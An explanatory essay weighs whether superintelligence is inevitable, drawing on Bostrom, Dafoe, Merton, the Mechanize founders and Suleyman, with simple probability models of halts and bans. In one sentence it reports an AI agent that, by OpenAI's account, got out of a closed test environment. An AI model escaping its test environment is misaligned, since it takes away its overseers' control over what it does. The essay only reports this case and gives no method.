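# Is superintelligence inevitable? The case for and against

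## Superintelligence and who is trying to build it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. No such system exists as of December 2026, but several large companies in the United States and China have said they intend to build one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its usual meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes his definition of it as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest." "Virtually all" is the most important part. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, but they can only play chess. "Greatly" matters too, since a system only a few percent better than good professionals would not qualify.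 The definition asks for a wide margin only where one is possible. In tic-tac-toe, for example, no intellect can do better than draw against perfect play.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone than superintelligence, is AI roughly as capable as a person in all areas. Definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI on its research pages as "a system that can solve human-level problems," while its 2018 charter uses a stricter definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Aguirre (2025) objects in *Keep the Future Human* that "human-level" doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, proposes that the letters stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that the term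 be reserved for systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. The AI of early 2025 did not meet that definition, because some systems were highly capable but narrow, and others were general but needed constant supervision.

The line between AGI and superintelligence is blurry. A machine that matched the leading expert in every field would already surpass any single human, because nobody leads in more than a field or two. Aguirre adds that such machines could run hundreds of times faster than people and work together in far larger groups. Journalists sometimes merge the two terms, as when Euronews (2026) spelled out AGI as "artificial general superintelligence." The distinction is still worth keeping, because someone can think AGI is close to certain and also think that people could decline to go much further.

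### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company or state body that trains such models. Nearly all frontier models are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Aguirre puts the number of weights at billions or trillions. Training is the process in which a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the network scores better on some task. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, even the developers cannot read them and work out what the model will do.

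Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The pretraining loss measures its error, and a lower loss means a stronger model to build on. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one in four, its loss is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 4, meaning the model is as uncertain as someone picking blindly among four equally likely words. OpenAI's leaders call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ," as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Predicting words is connected to intelligence because a model that has learned some mathematics or programming is better at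 predicting the last line of a proof or the next line of a computer program.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a programming task with a set of tests, and the model makes many attempts. Another program runs the tests, and training then adjusts the weights to make the steps that led to passing attempts more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics and notes that it is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a new research direction. Developers can use human ratings for such tasks, but ratings are expensive and people disagree.

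Both stages use compute, the processing power that goes into training or running AI. Developers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of the next few years, gives 3 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, which is almost 70 times as many.

The operations run on specialized chips, which only a handful of companies can make. Developers install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers, which need electricity on the scale of a national grid. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has announced more than 30 gigawatts of committed computing capacity, according to the AI news site Aigazine, though most of it has yet to be built. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers also need data, both text for pretraining and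 problems with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. Researchers supply better training methods, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Because of this algorithmic progress, counting chips alone understates how fast the field moves.

In early 2025, Aguirre estimated annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars and compared the resources going into it to a dozen Manhattan Projects. Much of the spending comes before the revenue to cover it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things OpenAI does that "look weird" from outside.

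### The developers and what they say they want

In the United States, the frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google (with its research arm DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft also trains its own large models. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose models are some months behind the American leaders. They publish many of these as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

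Aguirre points out that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to develop AGI. DeepMind's mission was "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else." Superintelligence is a more recent goal, and the companies differ in how openly they use the word.

OpenAI has used the term most. Kokotajlo and colleagues quote Altman saying the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word." In *Ten years* (2025), an essay for OpenAI's anniversary that December, Altman wrote that in ten more years "we are almost certain to build superintelligence." When OpenAI rewrote its principles in April 2026, Euronews noted that they gave less space to AGI than the 2018 charter had, and more to distributing the technology widely. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports strong progress toward an automated AI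 researcher by March 2028. Such a system would be a tool for building more capable systems, so the April change in emphasis does not seem to have changed the direction of the research.

Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team later that year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to start Safe Superintelligence, which has announced no product other than superintelligence. In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks about AGI, but Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told his company's developer conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim.

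Anthropic mostly avoids both terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI." In a 2024 essay, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and running in millions of copies at well above human speed, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

Such statements are easy to make, and companies that need investors and recruits have reason to promise a great deal. Their purchases of chips and power are better evidence of what they intend. A company that wanted only to sell today's chatbots at a profit would not need to commit to anything like 30 gigawatts.

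### Where capability stands in December 2026

In the anniversary essay of December 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had an AI that could do better than most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that it had an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

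METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main result, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

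METR also tested the models on work that calls for judgment, and they did badly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. OpenAI's internal figures from the same week are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, which mostly involve watching for trouble, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

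So a model can finish a task that takes a person a week and still be of no use in designing an exam. This is partly because of how developers train these systems. Programming tasks that come with tests are ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answer, but there is no comparable check for whether a research idea is good. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a skeptical conclusion from this kind of gap. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons people extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

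Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a week-long time horizon as a week of real office work, but it does not show that progress stops on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Naam reports that the horizon OpenAI observes in its research work also grew between June and October 2026, though much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Today's models are superhuman at some tasks but unreliable at a shrinking number of others, so they are not superintelligent by any reasonable reading of "virtually all."

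### Building what one warns against

The leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, as Aguirre notes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warning of the dangers and hoping for a slowdown just as the company laid out its progress in getting AI to do AI research. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace across the industry. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, treats this as a rare agreement between rivals.

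On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's statement *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

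They want common rules because they think cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own account, an AI agent got out of a closed test environment, and that in September the company paused work on its strongest models at "a real competitive cost." Anthropic justifies its existence with a related argument that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

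A developer who believes superintelligence will arrive regardless of what it does can think the technology might be catastrophic and still build it with a fairly clear conscience, since stopping would only change who gets there first. Competitors who believe this will reason the same way, and so may governments. Are they right that superintelligence would arrive whatever any one of them decided, and would it still arrive if they all agreed not to build it?

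## What it means to call a technology inevitable

In a January 2026 essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable." By "inevitable" he might mean that no company can hold powerful AI back by itself, or that the whole world acting together could not. The second claim is much bolder and needs different evidence.

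### Five claims in one word

When people call a technology inevitable, they may be making any of five claims:

1. It is possible. The laws of physics allow it, and people could in principle make it.
2. It is very probable. Taking everything into account, including any attempts to stop it, it will most likely arrive.
3. It will come by default, meaning that it will arrive if nobody intervenes.
4. No single actor can stop it. If one company or country gave it up, others would still build it.
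5. All actors together cannot stop it. Even a joint effort by everyone able to build it would fail.

An outcome can be the default without being probable. A bath with the tap running will overflow by default, but baths rarely overflow because somebody usually turns off the tap. A technology can also be very probable even though its builders could easily stop it by acting together, because they are unlikely to agree to do so.

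A group of actors may be able to stop a technology even if no single one can, which is easy to overlook. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Google and Anthropic would carry on. This is good evidence that OpenAI cannot prevent superintelligence alone, but not evidence about what would happen if all three stopped along with their Chinese competitors. Some actors also have more influence than others. A start-up that gives up AI research changes almost nothing, but one of the few chipmakers (or the government that regulates it) might be able to slow everyone else down.

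The claims come apart in some familiar cases:

| | Possible | Very probable | Comes by default | No single actor can stop it | All together cannot stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar eclipse | True | True | True | True | True |
| Run on a sound bank, once a rumor has spread | True | True | True | True of any one depositor | False |
| The transistor, as of 1947 | True | True | True | True | Unknown |
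| Human cloning | Almost certainly true | Unclear | Probably true | True | False so far |

An eclipse is inevitable in every sense, whatever anyone believes about it. The American sociologist Robert Merton made this point about Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. His paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) contrasts the comet with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumor spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, so they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. A single depositor who sees through the rumor and leaves the money in loses it without saving the bank. But if all the depositors had left their money in, the bank would have survived.

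Bell Labs built the first transistor, the switch used in modern electronics, in December 1947, and physicists in Paris independently built a very similar device within months. Bell Labs therefore could not have prevented the transistor by losing interest. Nobody knows whether all the world's laboratories and governments could have prevented it, because none of them had any reason to try. The same is true of many technologies that look inevitable in hindsight. They show that people usually build useful things when nobody objects, but they provide little evidence about whether people will build a technology that many oppose.

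Biologists have cloned sheep and monkeys, so human cloning is very likely possible. But 30 years after the first cloned sheep, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists. Someone who thinks human cloning is inevitable can still reply that it just hasn't happened yet.

### How competition could force the outcome

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society. Scholars have mostly used the label to dismiss one another's work. In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, argued that the label is more useful as a name for a family of claims that differ in how much they emphasize two tendencies of technology. One is autonomy, the tendency to develop in ways that nobody chose or controls. The other is social shaping, the tendency to change how people live, work and govern themselves.

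A person can believe that technology shapes society without believing that it develops autonomously, outside human control, or the reverse. Many people, for example, expect AI to transform society but think governments can decide how far to take it. The question of whether superintelligence is inevitable is about whether technology develops autonomously.

Dafoe also distinguished claims by their scale. Constructivists, the scholars who emphasize human choice, tend to study particular inventions up close, and they find engineers, customers and officials making real decisions. Determinists tend to look at whole civilizations over long periods, where many of those decisions cancel out. Both can be right. For example, countries chose different plugs and voltages, but every industrial country ended up with electricity. On this view, even if many of the OpenAI board's decisions could have gone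 the other way, we would learn little from studying them about whether anyone builds superintelligence this century.

A claim about autonomy needs a mechanism, since technology does not build itself. Dafoe proposes military and economic competition, and he calls his theory military-economic adaptationism. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he responded to the well-known saying that technology opens a door but does not force anyone through it. He said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and gains an advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

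Dafoe treats this as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, the broader theory that some combinations of technology and social organization spread at the expense of others. He expects war and trade to push societies down predictable paths because they are strong selection pressures. Where those pressures are weaker, taste, politics and accident have more influence.

Dafoe's account explains well why no single actor could stop a technology. It is a weaker argument that all of them together could not, because the pressure comes from rivals who go ahead, and it disappears if the rivals can make a deal and check that everyone keeps it. The account also assumes that the technology benefits whoever adopts it. If a superintelligence escaped its builder's control, the groups that had held back would not have lost out to a fitter competitor. Finally, the account begins with a technology that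 already exists and gives somebody an edge. Nobody has superintelligence, so developers are responding to an advantage they expect a rival to gain, and they could be wrong.

### Soon, eventually and never

Bostrom has made the best-known case that a technology can be inevitable in the long run even if nobody can say when it will come. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he compares this to a journey where it is hard to guess where the traveler will be after one hour, although everyone knows where the traveler will be after five.

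Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease," people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He returned to it in later work, and the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* lists the book *Superintelligence* among the places where it appears. Under the conjecture, funding and policy can change the order in which capabilities arrive but cannot prevent them permanently. Bostrom's reason is that neglected technologies become easier to develop as other science and technology advances. Either somebody finds an indirect route to the same capability, or better instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

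The condition about development efforts leaves only a narrow exception, because it covers science and technology as a whole. A treaty that stopped AI research while neuroscience, mathematics and chip-making continued would not fall under the exception, so if the conjecture is true, such a treaty could only delay superintelligence. The exception would apply if civilization collapsed or all research ended.

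Bostrom does not claim to have proved the conjecture, and he describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be consistent with physics but so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as the rest of science continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence, if it worked, would be an example. He adds that someone can find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions.

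History is little help in deciding whether exceptions exist, because a defender of the conjecture can always say that people will eventually build what they have not built yet. The conjecture is also about obtaining a capability, which Bostrom distinguishes from using it. Countries have, for example, kept nuclear weapons for decades without firing them. The distinction may be less reassuring for superintelligence, since many of the feared dangers begin as soon as the system is running.

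"Eventually" can also be too far off to matter for a decision. A government that delayed superintelligence by 40 years would not refute Bostrom, but it would give a generation of researchers time to work on making superintelligence safe. An argument that preventing a technology is hopeless does not show that delaying it is hopeless too.

### Putting numbers on it

The probability that somebody builds superintelligence by a given date depends on whether there is a halt, meaning a stop to all work that raises the most advanced capabilities, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met:

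P(built) = P(no halt) × P(built if no halt) + P(halt) × P(built if halt)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of superintelligence by some date is 80% without a halt and 20% with one. The 20% accounts for cheating, secret projects and an early end to the halt. If the chance of a halt is 25%, the overall probability of superintelligence by that date is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65, or 65%.

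Several of the five claims correspond to parts of this formula. "Very probable" is a claim about the overall probability. "It will come by default" is a claim that P(built if no halt) is high. The claim that all actors together cannot stop it means that P(built if halt) is nearly as high, so a halt would make hardly any difference. People who agree on one of these numbers can disagree about the rest. For example, two forecasters might agree about the technology, accepting both the 80% and the 20%, but disagree about politics. If one puts the chance of a halt at 5% and the other at 50%, their overall probabilities are 77% and 50%.

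The date matters too, because a halt that works for ten years may not work for a hundred. Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing in each year that it lasts. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the yearly chance of collapse is 5%, the ban has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly risk stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of survival shrinks toward zero over time. A ban that would be a great success by the standards of most treaties can therefore still be unlikely to last forever.

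The risk could change over time. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that it would grow, because the forbidden technology gets easier to build as other fields advance. If the risk began at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point each year, the ban's chance of lasting a century would fall from 37% to about 0.2%. But a ban could also grow stronger with age, as inspectors gained experience and people came to take it for granted. If the yearly risk began at 5% and each year's risk were 5% smaller than the last, the chance that the ban never collapsed would be about 36%. A permanent ban is therefore mathematically possible, but the yearly risk would have to keep shrinking quickly for as long as people are able to build the technology.

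### The idle argument

Some people conclude that if something is inevitable, there is no point in acting. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, and Cicero's *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC, preserves a version about a sick man. He is fated either to recover or not to recover, and what is fated will happen whether or not he sees a doctor, so seeing one is pointless. Cicero notes that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

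Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from compound ones. It might be a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. In a compound fact, the outcome and the steps leading to it are fated together. Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus "whether or not" he sleeps with a woman, and Milo cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, the sick man may be fated to recover by seeing the doctor, in which case the visit is not pointless.

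Carneades, a later philosopher of a rival school, thought this reasoning was hasty. He argued that if an unbroken chain of earlier causes fixes everything, it also fixes the decision to see the doctor, and nothing is in our power. Since some things plainly are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. This is a serious objection to Chrysippus' view of freedom, but it does not make the idle argument sound. Even if earlier causes settle every choice, seeing a doctor may still make a patient more likely to recover.

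Superintelligence is a compound fact, because it will exist only if people train it, pay for it and supply it with electricity. It could still arrive whether or not one particular person or company works on it, which would give that person or company a reason to doubt that quitting will help. A group large enough to change the outcome would have no such reason. Even someone sure that superintelligence is coming can try to affect when it comes and how it goes. According to Axios, Amodei calls for quick and intelligent intervention to avoid damage to civilization, so he does not treat "inevitable" as a reason to do nothing.

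### Whether believing it helps to make it true

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, a bank fails because people believe it will. In another, which is closer to the AI race, two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each responds to the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it. The people who predicted the war then cite it as proof that they were right all along.

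Developers could fall into the same loop, each taking the others' speed as a reason to hurry.

To test whether a prophecy is self-fulfilling, the sociologist Michael Biggs asks in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) whether a different belief, with everything else unchanged, would have led to a different outcome. He doubts that Merton's main example passes. Merton thought that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be inferior, and that the poor schooling then produced results that seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalization for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have improved the schools. The belief that superintelligence is inevitable may likewise be an excuse for building it rather than a cause. If companies are building it for profit and governments want it for military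 power, they might carry on even if they became convinced that it was avoidable.

Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. Merton's depositors do not realize that their own withdrawals are ruining the bank. British drivers keep to the left because everyone else does, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The leading AI developers seem somewhere in between. Judging by their calls for common rules, OpenAI and Anthropic understand that they are in a race with each other. Telling them that superintelligence is avoidable would not be enough to stop them, because they would have to stop together, just as British drivers who learned that their rule is arbitrary would still have to switch sides together.

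It is hard to measure how much the belief matters, because there is only one AI race and nobody can rerun it with less fatalistic participants. By contrast, researchers can give patients a dummy painkiller to see whether expecting relief brings relief, and economic historians can check whether a bank's finances predicted its failure and suspect panic where they did not. The formula still shows where the belief could have an effect. If politicians and voters think a halt is impossible, they will put less effort into arranging one. In the illustration above, if this cut the chance of a halt from 25% to 10%, the probability of superintelligence would rise from 65% to 74%. The belief would have been partly self-fulfilling, but it would still have been wrong to say that nothing could be done.

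A prediction can also defeat itself if people hear it and act to prevent the predicted outcome. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy." If alarm about superintelligence raised the chance of a halt to 50%, the same arithmetic would lower the probability of superintelligence to 50%. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people hear "this is coming unless we act" or "this is coming whatever we do."

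Dotson (2015), who studies how people come to see technologies as unavoidable, notes that scholars have long recognized an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism. If a technology is coming regardless, citizens have nothing to vote on. Dafoe acknowledges the complaint that talk of inevitable AGI takes away people's agency, but he thinks a naive idea of what is possible hurts those who want to shape history, and that they should put their effort where it can have a lasting effect. He has a point, provided that people hear the specific claim. Someone who learns that no company can stop superintelligence alone has good reason to work on an agreement among all companies instead of trying to persuade one to quit.

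## The argument that superintelligence is inevitable

People who think superintelligence is coming whatever anyone decides usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Developers can obtain everything they need to build superintelligence.
2. Unless someone deliberately intervenes, they will keep working until they have built it.
3. Each company or state able to build it does better by building than by abstaining, whatever the others do.
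4. Only an enforceable agreement could therefore hold them all back, and they will not reach one in time.
5. So somebody will build superintelligence.

The premises support different senses of "inevitable." Premise 1 supports only the claim that superintelligence is possible. "Possible" here means more than physically possible, since a machine that physics allows could still need more electricity or data than anyone could gather. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that superintelligence comes by default. Premise 3 adds that no single actor can stop it. With Premise 4, which is a forecast about politics, the argument supports "very probable."

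Even if all the premises are true, the actors might be able to stop superintelligence by acting together. Premise 4 is only that they will fail to agree in time. To show that they could not stop it, a defender would have to add that developers would build superintelligence even under a working agreement. Bostrom's completion conjecture comes close to that claim, but it is about the very long run.

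Doubts about each premise also add up. Someone who gives premise 1 a 90% chance, and each later premise a 90% chance if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about 66%. The conclusion is at least that likely, because superintelligence could still arrive if a premise were false.

The argument doesn't require every developer to want to build superintelligence, because one that can build it and refuses to stop is enough. The United States and China have about nine well-known frontier developers. If each had an even chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would stop would be 1 in 512. But governments can give orders to companies. If Washington and Beijing each made one decision for all the developers in their own country, again with independent even odds, the chance that all nine would stop would rise to 1 in 4.

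Premise 4 also leaves out restraint that doesn't depend on agreement. A country that controls a scarce input, such as advanced chips, can hold back its rivals without their consent, although this doesn't restrain the country itself.

### The stream and the valley

The fullest statement of the determinist view is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. It compares humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley." People can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water still gets to the bottom. The paper is about AI that can do every human job and does not mention superintelligence by name, but its reasoning easily extends to superintelligence because those jobs include AI research.

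They first argue that people discover technologies more than they design them. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so the order is largely fixed. As evidence, they point to inventors and civilizations that independently developed the same things. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for over 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, currency and a professional army.

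Barnett and colleagues then argue that societies can give up a technology only if something else does the job about as well. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas also generate electricity, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. Human cloning is a possible counterexample, but they reply that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. AI that could do any job would bring benefits quickly and everywhere, so they expect efforts to prevent it to fail.

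The point about substitutes is the best part of the essay, because it gives a reason why past successes at restraint might not be repeated. Drago's *Technocalvinism* proposes a substitute for AI that replaces people, namely AI that helps them do their jobs. Barnett and colleagues had already answered that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. On cost alone, they are probably right in the long run. But people can sometimes create a substitute that the market has not yet supplied. Drago notes that solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors paid to develop them.

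Drago's title compares the Mechanize view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. His main objection is that nothing could refute the Mechanize view, because its defenders can say that any technology people developed offered a decisive advantage and any they left alone did not. This is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues treat history. It is less fair to their view of AI, which they have committed to in advance and which would be wrong if countries were able to fully automate labor but chose not to for several generations.

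Drago also lists choices that sped AI up. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Barnett and colleagues tie AI progress more closely to hardware. They estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. But that gap comes from a history in which Google, the donors and OpenAI made these choices, so we can't infer from it how long the gap would have been if they had chosen differently.

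The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable." If engineers can hasten full automation, other people can presumably delay it, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible. They think it would be a mistake because it would postpone the cures and wealth that automation would bring. This is a different argument from inevitability, and a much less developed one. Keller, who is more of a technological determinist than most, complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that they spend a paragraph and a half on it and offer no evidence.

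### What simultaneous discovery proves

Barnett and colleagues cite some remarkable coincidences. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists almost 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. The list includes calculus, oxygen, natural selection and sunspots, which four astronomers are credited with discovering in 1611. The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases "multiples" and thought the history of science contained thousands of them. He also found that people had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiples, and in *Resistance to the Systematic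 Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) he named Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among those who had noticed the pattern.

Merton went further and treated discoveries made by only one person as the exceptions. As the historian Brooke explains, Merton thought that others would have made most of these discoveries too if the first person had not published. He took scientists' worry about being first as evidence, because they would not hurry to publish unless they expected a rival to make the same discovery.

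But Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" only once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Developments within science or the needs of society can draw that attention. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a passage in which he says invention in 17th-century England depended partly on expanding capitalism. If a society stopped paying people to work on a problem, one of his conditions might no longer hold, so his claim is about what happens by default.

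A list of multiples also shows only that they happen, not how often, because its compilers looked for them and did not count the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If their projects were half finished on average, researchers would be beaten to the result in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where a database records nearly all the protein models that researchers complete, separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9% of cases. The rate for US patents was about 0.02%.

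Clancy uses these figures to estimate how likely an idea is to reappear if a researcher drops it. If somebody else has a 2% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that somebody does within 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With a 3% yearly chance, it is about 46%. So the typical idea has a less than even chance of reappearing within two decades.

The estimate assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that all ideas are alike, and Clancy doubts both. The rates are also low partly because researchers stop looking for a result once they have read it, as Merton would expect. This happens less in wartime, when rivals can't read each other's work. During the First World War, the topics of scientific papers on the two sides drifted further apart each year. An idea can evidently be ready to be discovered for decades without everyone finding it. During the Cold War, the Harvard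 mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, and it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on similar ones.

On this point, the determinists still have the stronger case about superintelligence. Clancy finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, and few ideas are more obviously important than superintelligence. Thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better ways to train AI, and the leading Chinese developers are only months behind the American ones. If one laboratory missed an important method, another would probably find it fairly soon.

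But finding a method is only part of building a superintelligence. Newton and Leibniz needed almost no equipment to invent calculus, so a government that wanted to prevent it would have had to monitor a very large number of people. Frontier models require far more equipment and electricity, and preventing the next one would mean dealing with about nine developers and a handful of chipmakers. Simultaneous discoveries, including the transistor, show that ideas become easier to find once the earlier work is done, but they are weak evidence that projects costing billions of dollars will go ahead when powerful governments are determined to stop them.

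Algorithmic progress may weaken this reply over time, because the more people can afford the project, the harder it becomes to stop.

### Suleyman's containment problem

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. In the opening of *The Coming Wave*, his 2023 book with Michael Bhaskar, reprinted by Porchlight Books, he describes a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads everywhere. Inventors soon lose control of how people use their inventions. Thomas Edison, for example, meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and he was horrified that most buyers just wanted music.

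Suleyman calls this the containment problem. In another extract, in Rowe's *From the Page* (2025), he defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage. The book's opening says that containing AI and synthetic biology appears to be "not possible."

Yet a later chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible," and the book ends with ten steps toward containment, including new treaties, and export controls to slow AI down. Mitcham and Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, find many of these proposals naive. They add that professional historians would call it simplistic to picture technology as a series of waves.

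One problem is that Suleyman's definition of containment covers both preventing a technology from existing and controlling it once it exists. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, he concedes that past containment has largely failed, and gives the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing as an example. But in an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he cited aircraft as a success, because strict licensing has made them "unbelievably safe." Aircraft still spread around the world, so they are contained only in the sense that their use is controlled.

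Suleyman's law describes how a technology spreads once someone has built it, so it has little bearing on the first sense, which determines whether superintelligence arrives at all. The law does lend some support to premise 4, because if the means of building superintelligence keep getting cheaper, an agreement will have to cover more companies and countries every year.

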